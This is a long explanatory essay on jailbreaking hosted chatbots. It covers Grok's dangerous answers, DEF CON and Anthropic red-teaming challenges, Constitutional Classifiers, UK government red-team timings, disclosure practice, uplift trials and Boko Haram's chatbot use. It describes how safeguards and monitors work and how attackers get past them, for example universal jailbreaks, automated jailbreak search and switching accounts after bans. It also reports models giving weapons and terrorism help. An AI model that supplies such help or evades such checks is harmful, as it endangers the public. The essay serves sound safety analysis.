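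Yet Stein-Perlman considers the misuse of hosted chatbots a relatively small problem. He expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then withdraw their models. This is a better defence of patching late than anything in xAI's frameworks. It works for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, but a biological attack could come without warning.

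### What a small team misses

Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the yearly Las Vegas hackers' conference DEF CON, makes a more careful argument for letting outsiders in. DEF CON published his essay in its first *Hackers' Almanack* in February 2025, under a heading describing AI red-teaming as "bullshit". *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) reported his criticism in the same newsletter that announced Grok 3.

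Cattell complains that AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean running a set of evaluations and reporting the scores. Evaluations test for problems somebody has already thought of. Nobody can cover every possible input to a language model, and even the largest companies can't afford the datasets it would take to try. A small team "at Microsoft, Stanford, NIST or the EU" will therefore always overlook some use.

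However, Cattell also thinks that the public cannot currently red-team a model properly, because developers don't document what their models are supposed to do. He wants model cards that state the intended uses and restrictions, and permanent disclosure programmes through which outsiders can report violations, with bounties for good reports. A report should include statistical evidence that a guardrail fails too easily. xAI skipped the first of these steps when it released Grok 3 and Grok 4 without model cards.

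Cattell says the aim is to make each break of a model "expensive and short lived", which an incomplete guardrail can do. He does not expect any of this to produce an unbreakable model.

He had helped to try out the idea at DEF CON in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers spent two days attacking OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel judged each report against the model's documentation and paid out $7,400 (the *Almanack* gives $7,850). Most reports were about getting past the guardrails. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, typically because they showed only one more instance of a known kind of failure, which might have been a fluke.

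To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for a single striking prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Hackers produced so many one-off jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. This annoyed one security engineer who had relied on them, but after several talks with the panel he learned to demonstrate systematic flaws and left with $2,350.

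The reports also led the panel to a mistake in its own set-up. When the filter around OLMo detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, which made jailbreaks easier. The crowd exposed something the organisers had missed, but only because experts spent two days in the room sorting the reports and coaching the people who wrote them. On X, the alarming posts are the ones that spread, and they may reveal little about the underlying fault.

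### Anthropic's public challenge

Two weeks before Grok 3 came out, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. The test ran from 3 to 10 February, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results. To clear all eight levels, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An AI grader compared the answers they got with those of a model without safeguards.

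Two days into the challenge, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the smaller prize was for passing with different jailbreaks on different levels.

The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on it, an average of 11 each. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and called another borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra awards for the two who had won neither prize. That is about $15 per hour of attack, which is cheap, though nearly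 all the participants worked for nothing.

Willison had objected at the start to counting only universal jailbreaks, because one that worked on some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. The results support him, since Anthropic's chart shows all 339 participants passing the first question, though that count may leave out people who didn't. How much this matters depends on whether a single answer is useful to an attacker. If a weapon-maker needs help over many steps, as OpenAI supposes, the number who passed every level, four, matters more, but a company should publish both figures.

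Anthropic had earlier run a closed test in which 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the open challenge found one in a similar number of hours. This fits Cattell's argument about small teams, though only loosely, because the closed test had ten questions and Anthropic had reworked the prototype in the meantime. The automatic grader also told challenge participants immediately whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

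The challenge showed Anthropic where its new classifiers were weak before the company relied on them. It added little danger, because Anthropic had not yet put the classifiers on its ordinary products, and anyone who wanted help with a chemical weapon would have found the normal version of Claude an easier target.

Pliny chose not to take part in the bounty. The show notes from Latent Space list the complaints: bugs in the interface, faulty judging, changing requirements and Anthropic's refusal to release the data. Anthropic's own account supports some of these complaints. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on the fourth question, although Anthropic calculates that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. Anthropic also introduced the prizes partway through and decided for itself which jailbreaks were universal.

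The objection to closed data is the most serious of these. Participants gave Anthropic thousands of hours of skilled work, and if the transcripts were public, other developers could learn from them and outsiders could check the judging. But the transcripts contain working jailbreaks and detailed answers about chemical weapons, so publishing them would have undone much of the containment. Anthropic released general descriptions of the techniques that worked. It could also have given edited transcripts to other developers and vetted researchers. That probably would not have satisfied Pliny, whose hacker collective, BT6, turns down work if it can't make the data public.

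Anthropic's next bounty, which ran until 18 May, was more private. It was by invitation only so that the company could give participants timely feedback, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

### What each arrangement costs

| | Release, then patch | Expert testing before release | Paid public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Grok 3 | Anthropic's closed test | Anthropic's February challenge |
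| Who attacks | Anyone, including people who mean harm | Invited testers | Anyone |
| Who hears of a hole first | Whoever finds it, and often everyone soon after | The company | Usually the company |
| Exposure before the fix | All users | Very little | Little, if nothing depends on the guardrail yet |
| Main weakness | Harm may come before the patch | Small teams overlook uses | Covers one subject for a short time |

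When a company releases a model first and patches it later, how long dangerous answers stay available depends on the company, and the public can do little to shorten that time. The LessWrong tester found Grok 4's answers about chemical weapons within two days of the model's release, but xAI had still not stopped them about seven weeks later.

A published technique can also keep working on other models after one company patches it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that some flaws affect many companies' models at once. When someone posts a jailbreak of that kind to embarrass one company, users of the other models can try it too, and those companies may not know they have anything to fix.

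Hurried patches tend to cover only certain wordings, as xAI's July keyword filters for Grok 4 did. Such filters are quick to add, but they block legitimate questions that contain the keywords and miss dangerous questions phrased in other ways. To fix the underlying fault, a company needs many varied examples of it, which the DEF CON panel was trying to collect with its $500.

Testers also have to read detailed descriptions of killing, suicide and abuse closely enough to judge whether an answer would be useful. Social media moderators have sued over the psychological harm that similar work caused them. A company can limit its testers' hours and pay for counselling, but a volunteer who spends a weekend getting Grok to produce such material has neither protection. Automatic grading reduces the reading but introduces errors like those in Anthropic's challenge.

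Someone who discovers that a model produces sexual images of children may break the law by keeping or sending the evidence. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one included guidance on such material.

### Whom to tell first

A person who finds a jailbreak has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing warns the public and pressures the company, but it also informs people who would misuse the jailbreak. If the finder tells only the company, the company may do nothing.

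People in software security have dealt with this problem for decades. In an appendix to the *Almanack*, the security specialist Adam Shostack describes their usual answer, coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker releases a fix, and the details become public afterwards. Finders commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the maker has released a fix. When contestants at DEF CON found a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, its developers released a fix in about a week.

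Reporting a flaw doesn't always go so well. Shostack tells of a researcher who found that an insurer's website displayed customers' full social security numbers. The researcher told the insurer and the state regulator, but months later the fault was still there, and going to the press would have drawn criminals to the site. The lock maker Digilock heard about a flaw months before the researchers' talk and sent a legal threat the day before it.

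A hypothetical example shows why finders start with a private report. Suppose one malicious user a week discovers a jailbreak independently, and the company would take 20 weeks to notice it unaided. If the finder says nothing, there are 20 misuses. Now suppose posting the jailbreak raises the rate to ten a week. If the company patches it within a week, there are 10 misuses, fewer than if the finder had said nothing. If the patch takes seven weeks, there are 70. A private report followed by a patch within a week leads to one. But if the company ignores private reports, there are 20 misuses again, and only the threat of publication is likely to make it act sooner.

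The user who posted Grok 3's answers about drugs and chemical weapons had already tried private messages, so going public was a reasonable way to pressure xAI. Describing the failure without showing the answers would have put fewer people at risk.

Shostack doubts that coordinated disclosure suits AI, because it is meant to protect a product's innocent customers, and with many uses of AI, disclosure harms only the company that runs the system. He is right about a chatbot that swears or insults its maker. But when a chatbot explains a nerve agent, the innocent parties are the people who might be attacked with it, and they are even less able to protect themselves than a software company's customers.

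Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of those policies, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies the company's model, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. The companies were more open to reports of threats to their own property than to reports that their products might help criminals. Model developers did better than most and typically specified which AI reports they would accept.

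People who do want to report a flaw face a lot of paperwork. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared have forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only three accept anonymous reports. Someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models must notify each company separately. The paper proposes a single form that sends a standard report to every affected developer. The form's designers consulted staff at seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not xAI.

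In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If so, much of the delay in fixing jailbreaks comes from poor communication, which is far easier to improve than the models.

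### When public attack lowers the risk

Whether public testing helps depends mostly on how much harm the worst answer could do. Releasing a chatbot and correcting it afterwards is defensible for slanted, false or insulting replies, because each does limited harm, people can see it on X, and a correction still does some good a week later. But someone seeking help with a weapon may need only a few days of access, so experts have to test the guardrails against weapons help before release, even though they will miss some flaws.

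A public challenge can then find some of what the experts missed, provided the answers it exposes add little to what people can already get. Anthropic met that condition by putting a new guardrail on an existing model, but inviting the public to attack a more capable model on the day of its release would not. The company also has to hear about a hole before the general public does, so it needs to answer people who report one and pay them enough to compete with the attention a viral post brings. After patching the hole, it should pay the finders to attack again with different wording.

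Patching holes after the public finds them doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the holes stay open in the copies already downloaded. Developers therefore have to attack the model to find them before release.

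## 2025 to early 2026: layered safeguards and how long they hold

Testers can check the claim that guardrails don't slow anyone down by running the same attacks on a model with and without its guardrail, or by timing how long skilled people take to break the guardrail. From early 2025, AI companies and the British government published results from both kinds of test.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

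In its public challenge, Anthropic tested a design it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that divides a subject into permitted and forbidden topics. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with purifying restricted ones.

Anthropic uses these rules to produce training data. A model without refusal training writes questions about every topic on the list and answers them. Software translates and rewords the examples and adds known jailbreaks, and a model invents new jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, including a large pool of ordinary text so they learn what not to flag. If a new danger appears, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new data.

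The two models are an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier runs while Claude is writing, because checking only finished answers would make users wait for every reply. After every word or so, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

### The same attacks with and without the classifiers

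The prototype that withstood Anthropic's closed test was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. In the best of the 113 reports that participants submitted, it still gave fully detailed answers to five of the ten questions. One participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak, until Anthropic found that a software error had let a little more text through after the classifier triggered.

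Anthropic then built a more practical version against chemical weapons and tested it with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, using techniques it had kept out of the training data. 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded when the classifiers were added. Like SplxAI's test of Grok 4, this comparison changed only the guardrail, so it is direct evidence that the guardrail stopped most of these attacks.

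But these were prepared attacks, and nobody adjusted them after seeing how the classifiers responded. Participants in the public challenge could adjust theirs, and four got through every level. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Participants who already had seven of the eight answers still needed at least three hours to get the last one. These participants were good at jailbreaking, and the automatic grader helped them.

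The practical version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so it mostly affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic argues that even a guardrail that often fails can stop a long project. In its simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model's weakness is that it treats the steps as independent, when a universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the next. Anthropic therefore concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks.

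### The biology safeguards of 2025

Anthropic put such classifiers into regular use in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

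Behind them, slower and more accurate classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offers up to $26,000 to people who report one. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as if it could. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that could be used for either good or harm. It also added the two-stage monitoring that it later used for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI bans users who seek help with biological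 weapons, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police.

The company used several layers because no single one was fully reliable. In its tests, the trained model gave a safe reply to 88% of difficult prompts from biologists. The first monitor recognised 96% of biology-related content, and the second caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. If the layers failed independently at those rates, about 2% of dangerous requests would get through. But the tests used different examples, and a good jailbreak may defeat several layers at once. FAR.AI attacked the system for 40 hours and got past some layers but not all. It warned that the monitoring could be a single point of failure.

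Both companies assume that a weapon-maker would need help over weeks or months. Anthropic expects this to take dozens of questions, and says its protection is weaker if a short conversation would be enough. It predicted that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. Over a two-month project, that could still mean 6 to 12 days of access, so the safeguards would interrupt the project but might not prevent it. An attacker could save up questions for those days, but someone whose experiment has just failed might have to wait a week for advice.

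The forecast relies on quick repairs. Anthropic tested its method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It had a language model write many variations on the older half and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer half, which was not used in the retraining, fell from 11% to 0.53%. The repair therefore covered more than the exact wording of known jailbreaks, which Pliny had doubted patches could do. Retraining took under an hour and checking another hour or two, although putting a new classifier into service can take days. False positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

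In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

### What the 2026 successor changed

In January 2026, Anthropic described a new design, Constitutional Classifiers++. The old output classifier checked only the answer, which can look harmless by itself but dangerous alongside the question. The new "exchange classifier" evaluates both together. It used 50% more computation than the old input and output classifiers combined.

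Anthropic reduced the computation its safeguards needed by screening every exchange with a lightweight check and sending only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first check doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can be oversensitive. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the software combined their two scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they catch more together than either does alone.

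Paid red-teamers attacked each stage of the design with eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a flaw as high-risk if it let attackers get answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Flaws that answered all eight questions | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
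|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. The number of flaws fell from 13 to one, but the old system also faced more than three times as many attempts. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, a split at least this favourable to the final version would occur about 15% of the time, so the test suggests that the final version is stronger but does not establish it.

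Refusals also fell less than it first appears. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in its 2025 paper, but the old system in this comparison already refused only 0.073%. The large improvement is in how much computing the system needs. If the old system added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%, which gives companies one less reason to leave such a guardrail out.

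The zeros in the table apply only to participants in Anthropic's bounty programme. Anthropic discloses in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic wrote the questions and the grading rules for all of these tests. The UK's AI Security Institute is more independent, although it works with the companies and tells them what it finds. Its red team has always found a universal jailbreak so far, and Davies, who leads the team, measures a safeguard by how long that takes.

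The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours, described earlier, was in the time experts needed to get a model to help with biological misuse. A jailbreak that was already public worked on the first model, while the second, released six months later, required a new attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the second model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak.

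The institute's comparison covers only two unnamed models, which it chose to show progress. Davies also said that, among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. So a customer could still choose a weakly protected model after the best ones had improved. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also found that attack costs differed more than a hundredfold among four models.

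Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. He used results from a public competition in which people attacked many models, and judged the models' ability by their scores on a difficult science test. The finding counts against a prediction he had once heard, that smarter models would simply understand when someone was trying to misuse them.

The competition doesn't prove Davies's view that companies' targeted investment made the difference, because nobody measured what each company had spent. The gap between five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms is more persuasive evidence. Both times are for the same model, so its general ability can't explain the gap, and biology was the area its developer had worked hardest to protect. Biology may also be easier to protect, as the institute notes, because some kinds of misuse have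 fewer similar legitimate requests that a filter must let through.

These results contradict the claim that guardrails slow no one down, at least for specialists attacking the best-protected subjects. Still, a determined group could easily spare seven hours. The skill to invent a new attack is harder to obtain. The UK AI Security Institute expects novices to take far longer, but it gives no timings for them.

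Researchers also disagree about how much a successful jailbreak gives the attacker. Anthropic found that jailbreaks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a hard multiple-choice science test, but 49% and 32% under two jailbreaks that Anthropic tried. Random guessing would score 25%. The institute's universal jailbreaks, by contrast, obtained answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. An attacker who uses the first jailbreak that works may therefore get poor advice, while one with the institute's skill may lose very little accuracy.

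Later results suggest that the better protection has spread beyond biology. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. That is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies had reported for harms other than biology, though he was describing a different model and didn't say which harms he meant. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

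Attackers are improving too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, a guardrail that now takes an expert seven hours to break may take much less time. Companies can run the same kind of search before release, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Davies thinks defenders are still "a long way from cracking it".

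The institute values safeguards for the delay they create between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can readily use it. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse.

### Repeated attempts and banned accounts

A long attack gives the company time to notice it. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described Davies's colleagues sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts before it complied. An ordinary customer who did that would be easy to spot.

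Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then about 63%, as calculated earlier. If the company closes the account after five failed attempts, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

With twenty accounts, an attacker would again have the full 100 attempts and the 63% chance of success. The attacker may also learn from each failure. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, and the attacker carries the lessons over to each new account.

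| Accounts used | Attempts | Chance of success without learning | Chance of success with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 15 | 14% | 72% |
| 10 | 50 | 39% | over 99% |

The rate of learning is invented, but the table shows that a ban is much weaker against someone who improves and can return. It still stops most people who make a few crude attempts and don't come back. To stop the others, the company has to make new accounts hard to get, for example by checking identities or recognising a payment card. It can also keep attackers from learning much by giving the same uninformative refusal each time. An attacker could instead practise on an open-weight model, where nobody can close the account, and bring over only the attacks that seem likely to transfer.

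A limit of five attempts does not stop someone who copies a working jailbreak and succeeds on the first try, because the company has no failures to count. The company has to find and patch the jailbreak itself.

Even then, a ban may end the project later. Suppose the attacker needs 40 answers, and each one carries a 5% chance that the slower monitoring will lead to the account being closed. The chance of getting all 40 from one account is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. An attacker who needed only one answer would escape detection 95% of the time. This difference is the main reason the length of a dangerous project matters so much to Anthropic and OpenAI.

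There is little public evidence of how quickly companies ban real attackers. OpenAI sent two days of its red-teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, which flagged every active red-teamer for human review. Staff then banned all their accounts. The company did not publish how many attempts each red-teamer had made before being banned, or whether any had already obtained a dangerous answer.

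## 2025 and 2026: Whether the answers help anyone do harm

A guardrail that takes an expert seven hours to break protects people only if the answers it blocks would help someone do harm. Onlookers who dismissed Grok 3's answers as public knowledge assumed that those answers would not help. Researchers test that assumption by measuring a chatbot's uplift, which is how much better people do with it than with an ordinary internet search.

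A common measure of uplift is the share of people who succeed at a task with a chatbot divided by the share who succeed with the internet alone. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot added nothing, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the share who succeeded.

A frightening transcript doesn't show how often people would succeed with a chatbot's help, or how often they would succeed with only a search engine. The users who posted Grok 3's instructions did not try to follow them, and nobody gave a comparison group the same task and a search engine.

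Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models, most of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* compares these responses with web search. For each request, software ran the equivalent searches and collected what a competent person would have found in a similar time. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what those searches found. Fifteen of the 27 models gave such help at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

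These results contradict the simplest version of the public-information argument, that a chatbot only repeats what a search would find. But they come from comparing one text with another. To find out whether a better text makes a person more capable, researchers have to test people on tasks.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

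Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus represented the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the participants who could use models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those who could not (6.6%).

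Hardly anyone in either group succeeded, so this doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to chatbots multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

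If 1,000 similar novices tried the core tasks, about 66 would succeed using the internet alone. With the models, the best guess is 87, but the interval runs from 45 to 155.

Participants with models did get further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. On the DNA task, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. Over the eight weeks, faith in the models fell among participants who used them and rose among those who didn't.

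The classifiers were off, so the uplift in this trial is roughly the most they could have prevented among similar people. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, however, and half were studying biological subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped fund the trial and might welcome a modest result. But Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used a model.

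### The same comparison on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on written and computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered biology questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

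| | Laboratory trial | Written trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success with internet only | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Success with models as well | 5.2% completed the core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
| Main estimate (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Ratio of odds 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

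Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without them. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models scored 22.2%, though they had at most 30 minutes per question, which may have held them back.

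In one long virology task, the models did not help. Participants without them scored 58% and those with them 53%, a difference that could be chance. Everyone in that task had received the published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage, because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, much of a chatbot's uplift in written tasks comes from finding and selecting public information. Even if "it's all on the internet," a beginner may have trouble finding it. But this was a single task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

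Several differences could explain why the gains were so much smaller in the laboratory. Besides knowing the correct answer, a person doing laboratory work has to keep cells alive and notice contamination. Experts write most biology tests in technical language that points towards the answer, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a bad reply. Even on written tests, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using them.

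Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. They relied on participants' written comments, and many of the test questions may have been ones that a guardrail is right to allow. They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter people better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A company that deliberately gave wrong answers would also mislead every honest biologist its classifier misjudged.

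### Stronger models since the trials

Both trials tested models much weaker than current ones. Laboratory participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools specialised in biology make fewer of the sequence errors that held their participants back, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Neither trial can be used to estimate how many more successes a stronger model would produce, because some of the obstacles lay in the participants' manual skill rather than in the advice.

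If open-weight models trail the best hosted models by four to ten months, as the estimates suggest, they caught up with the models in these trials by about spring 2026. Guardrails on hosted models can therefore do little now to prevent the uplift that the trials measured. They can still prevent the additional uplift from newer models, which is probably larger but could not be measured in these trials.

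### What two weapons specialists made of Grok's answers

A radio investigation by LBC obtained the answers from Grok. Lennie Phillips of RUSI, who had investigated chemical weapons in Syria for the international body that enforces the ban on them, said that Grok takes away "the mystery of lab work". He thought the answers would attract new users and also make them harder to detect, because the answers covered the mistakes that get people caught.

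James Milnes, a former specialist in such weapons at the Ministry of Defence and NATO, was less impressed. He said most of the knowledge had been available for years, and an attacker still needed the intent, the materials and the practical skill. He accepted that AI might help someone learn faster, but said it "does not replace real capability".

Phillips and Milnes disagree less than it seems. The number of attacks depends on how many people try, how many of them avoid detection, and how many of those can make the weapon work. Phillips was talking mainly about how many people try and how many get caught, and Milnes about competence. The laboratory trial supports Milnes, since nearly everyone failed with or without a model. It also gives Phillips some support, because people with models started more of the tasks.

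No trial has tested whether chatbots help people avoid detection. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests in a group that included operational security, meaning how to avoid getting caught. If Phillips is right, developers have guarded recipes more strongly than advice on avoiding detection.

Alexander Ghionis of the University of Sussex, who studies AI and chemical weapons, added that a fluent description can increase a project's apparent feasibility "much faster than real feasibility". That could lead more people to try and most of them to fail, possibly poisoning themselves or a neighbour. Neither Phillips nor Milnes thought guardrails were pointless. Phillips wanted laws that make companies prevent misuse, and Milnes wanted safety built into design, testing and monitoring.

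### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence of real misuse concerns conventional weapons. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and published her report on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, dates the group's use of chatbots to 2024 and the first half of 2025.

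HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary. The former members said chatbots had helped them identify captured equipment, repair weapons, make bombs more powerful and review attacks afterwards. One said the group had learned to send 20 fighters where it would once have sent 200. Juelich did not measure how much the chatbots added and does not claim they made any attack possible. Her interviewees were recalling events from months or years earlier, and a group that gains experience may build bigger bombs without a chatbot's help.

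Some of the help was plainly replaceable. Boko Haram members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and Pearl (2026) remarked in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that a good book on the subject would probably have done as well. But a fighter in a remote camp may not have the book or the time to read it. Juelich said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that the group used AI for whatever question came up.

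The chatbots did refuse some requests. Boko Haram dealt with this by having foreign operatives train selected commanders, setting up special units and switching accounts when a company blocked one. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to those units. Getting around the guardrails therefore took some effort, which an organisation with money, teachers and patience could manage. A teenager acting alone would find that harder. The interviews predate most of the stronger safeguards, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods still work. She also pointed out that one company's strong safeguards don't protect anyone if attackers can go to a careless competitor.

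### Poisons, bans and attacks

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most questions were about poisons. According to Pearl, experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, saying it refers cases it considers credible threats. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees thought some guides were simple enough for high school biology students to follow.

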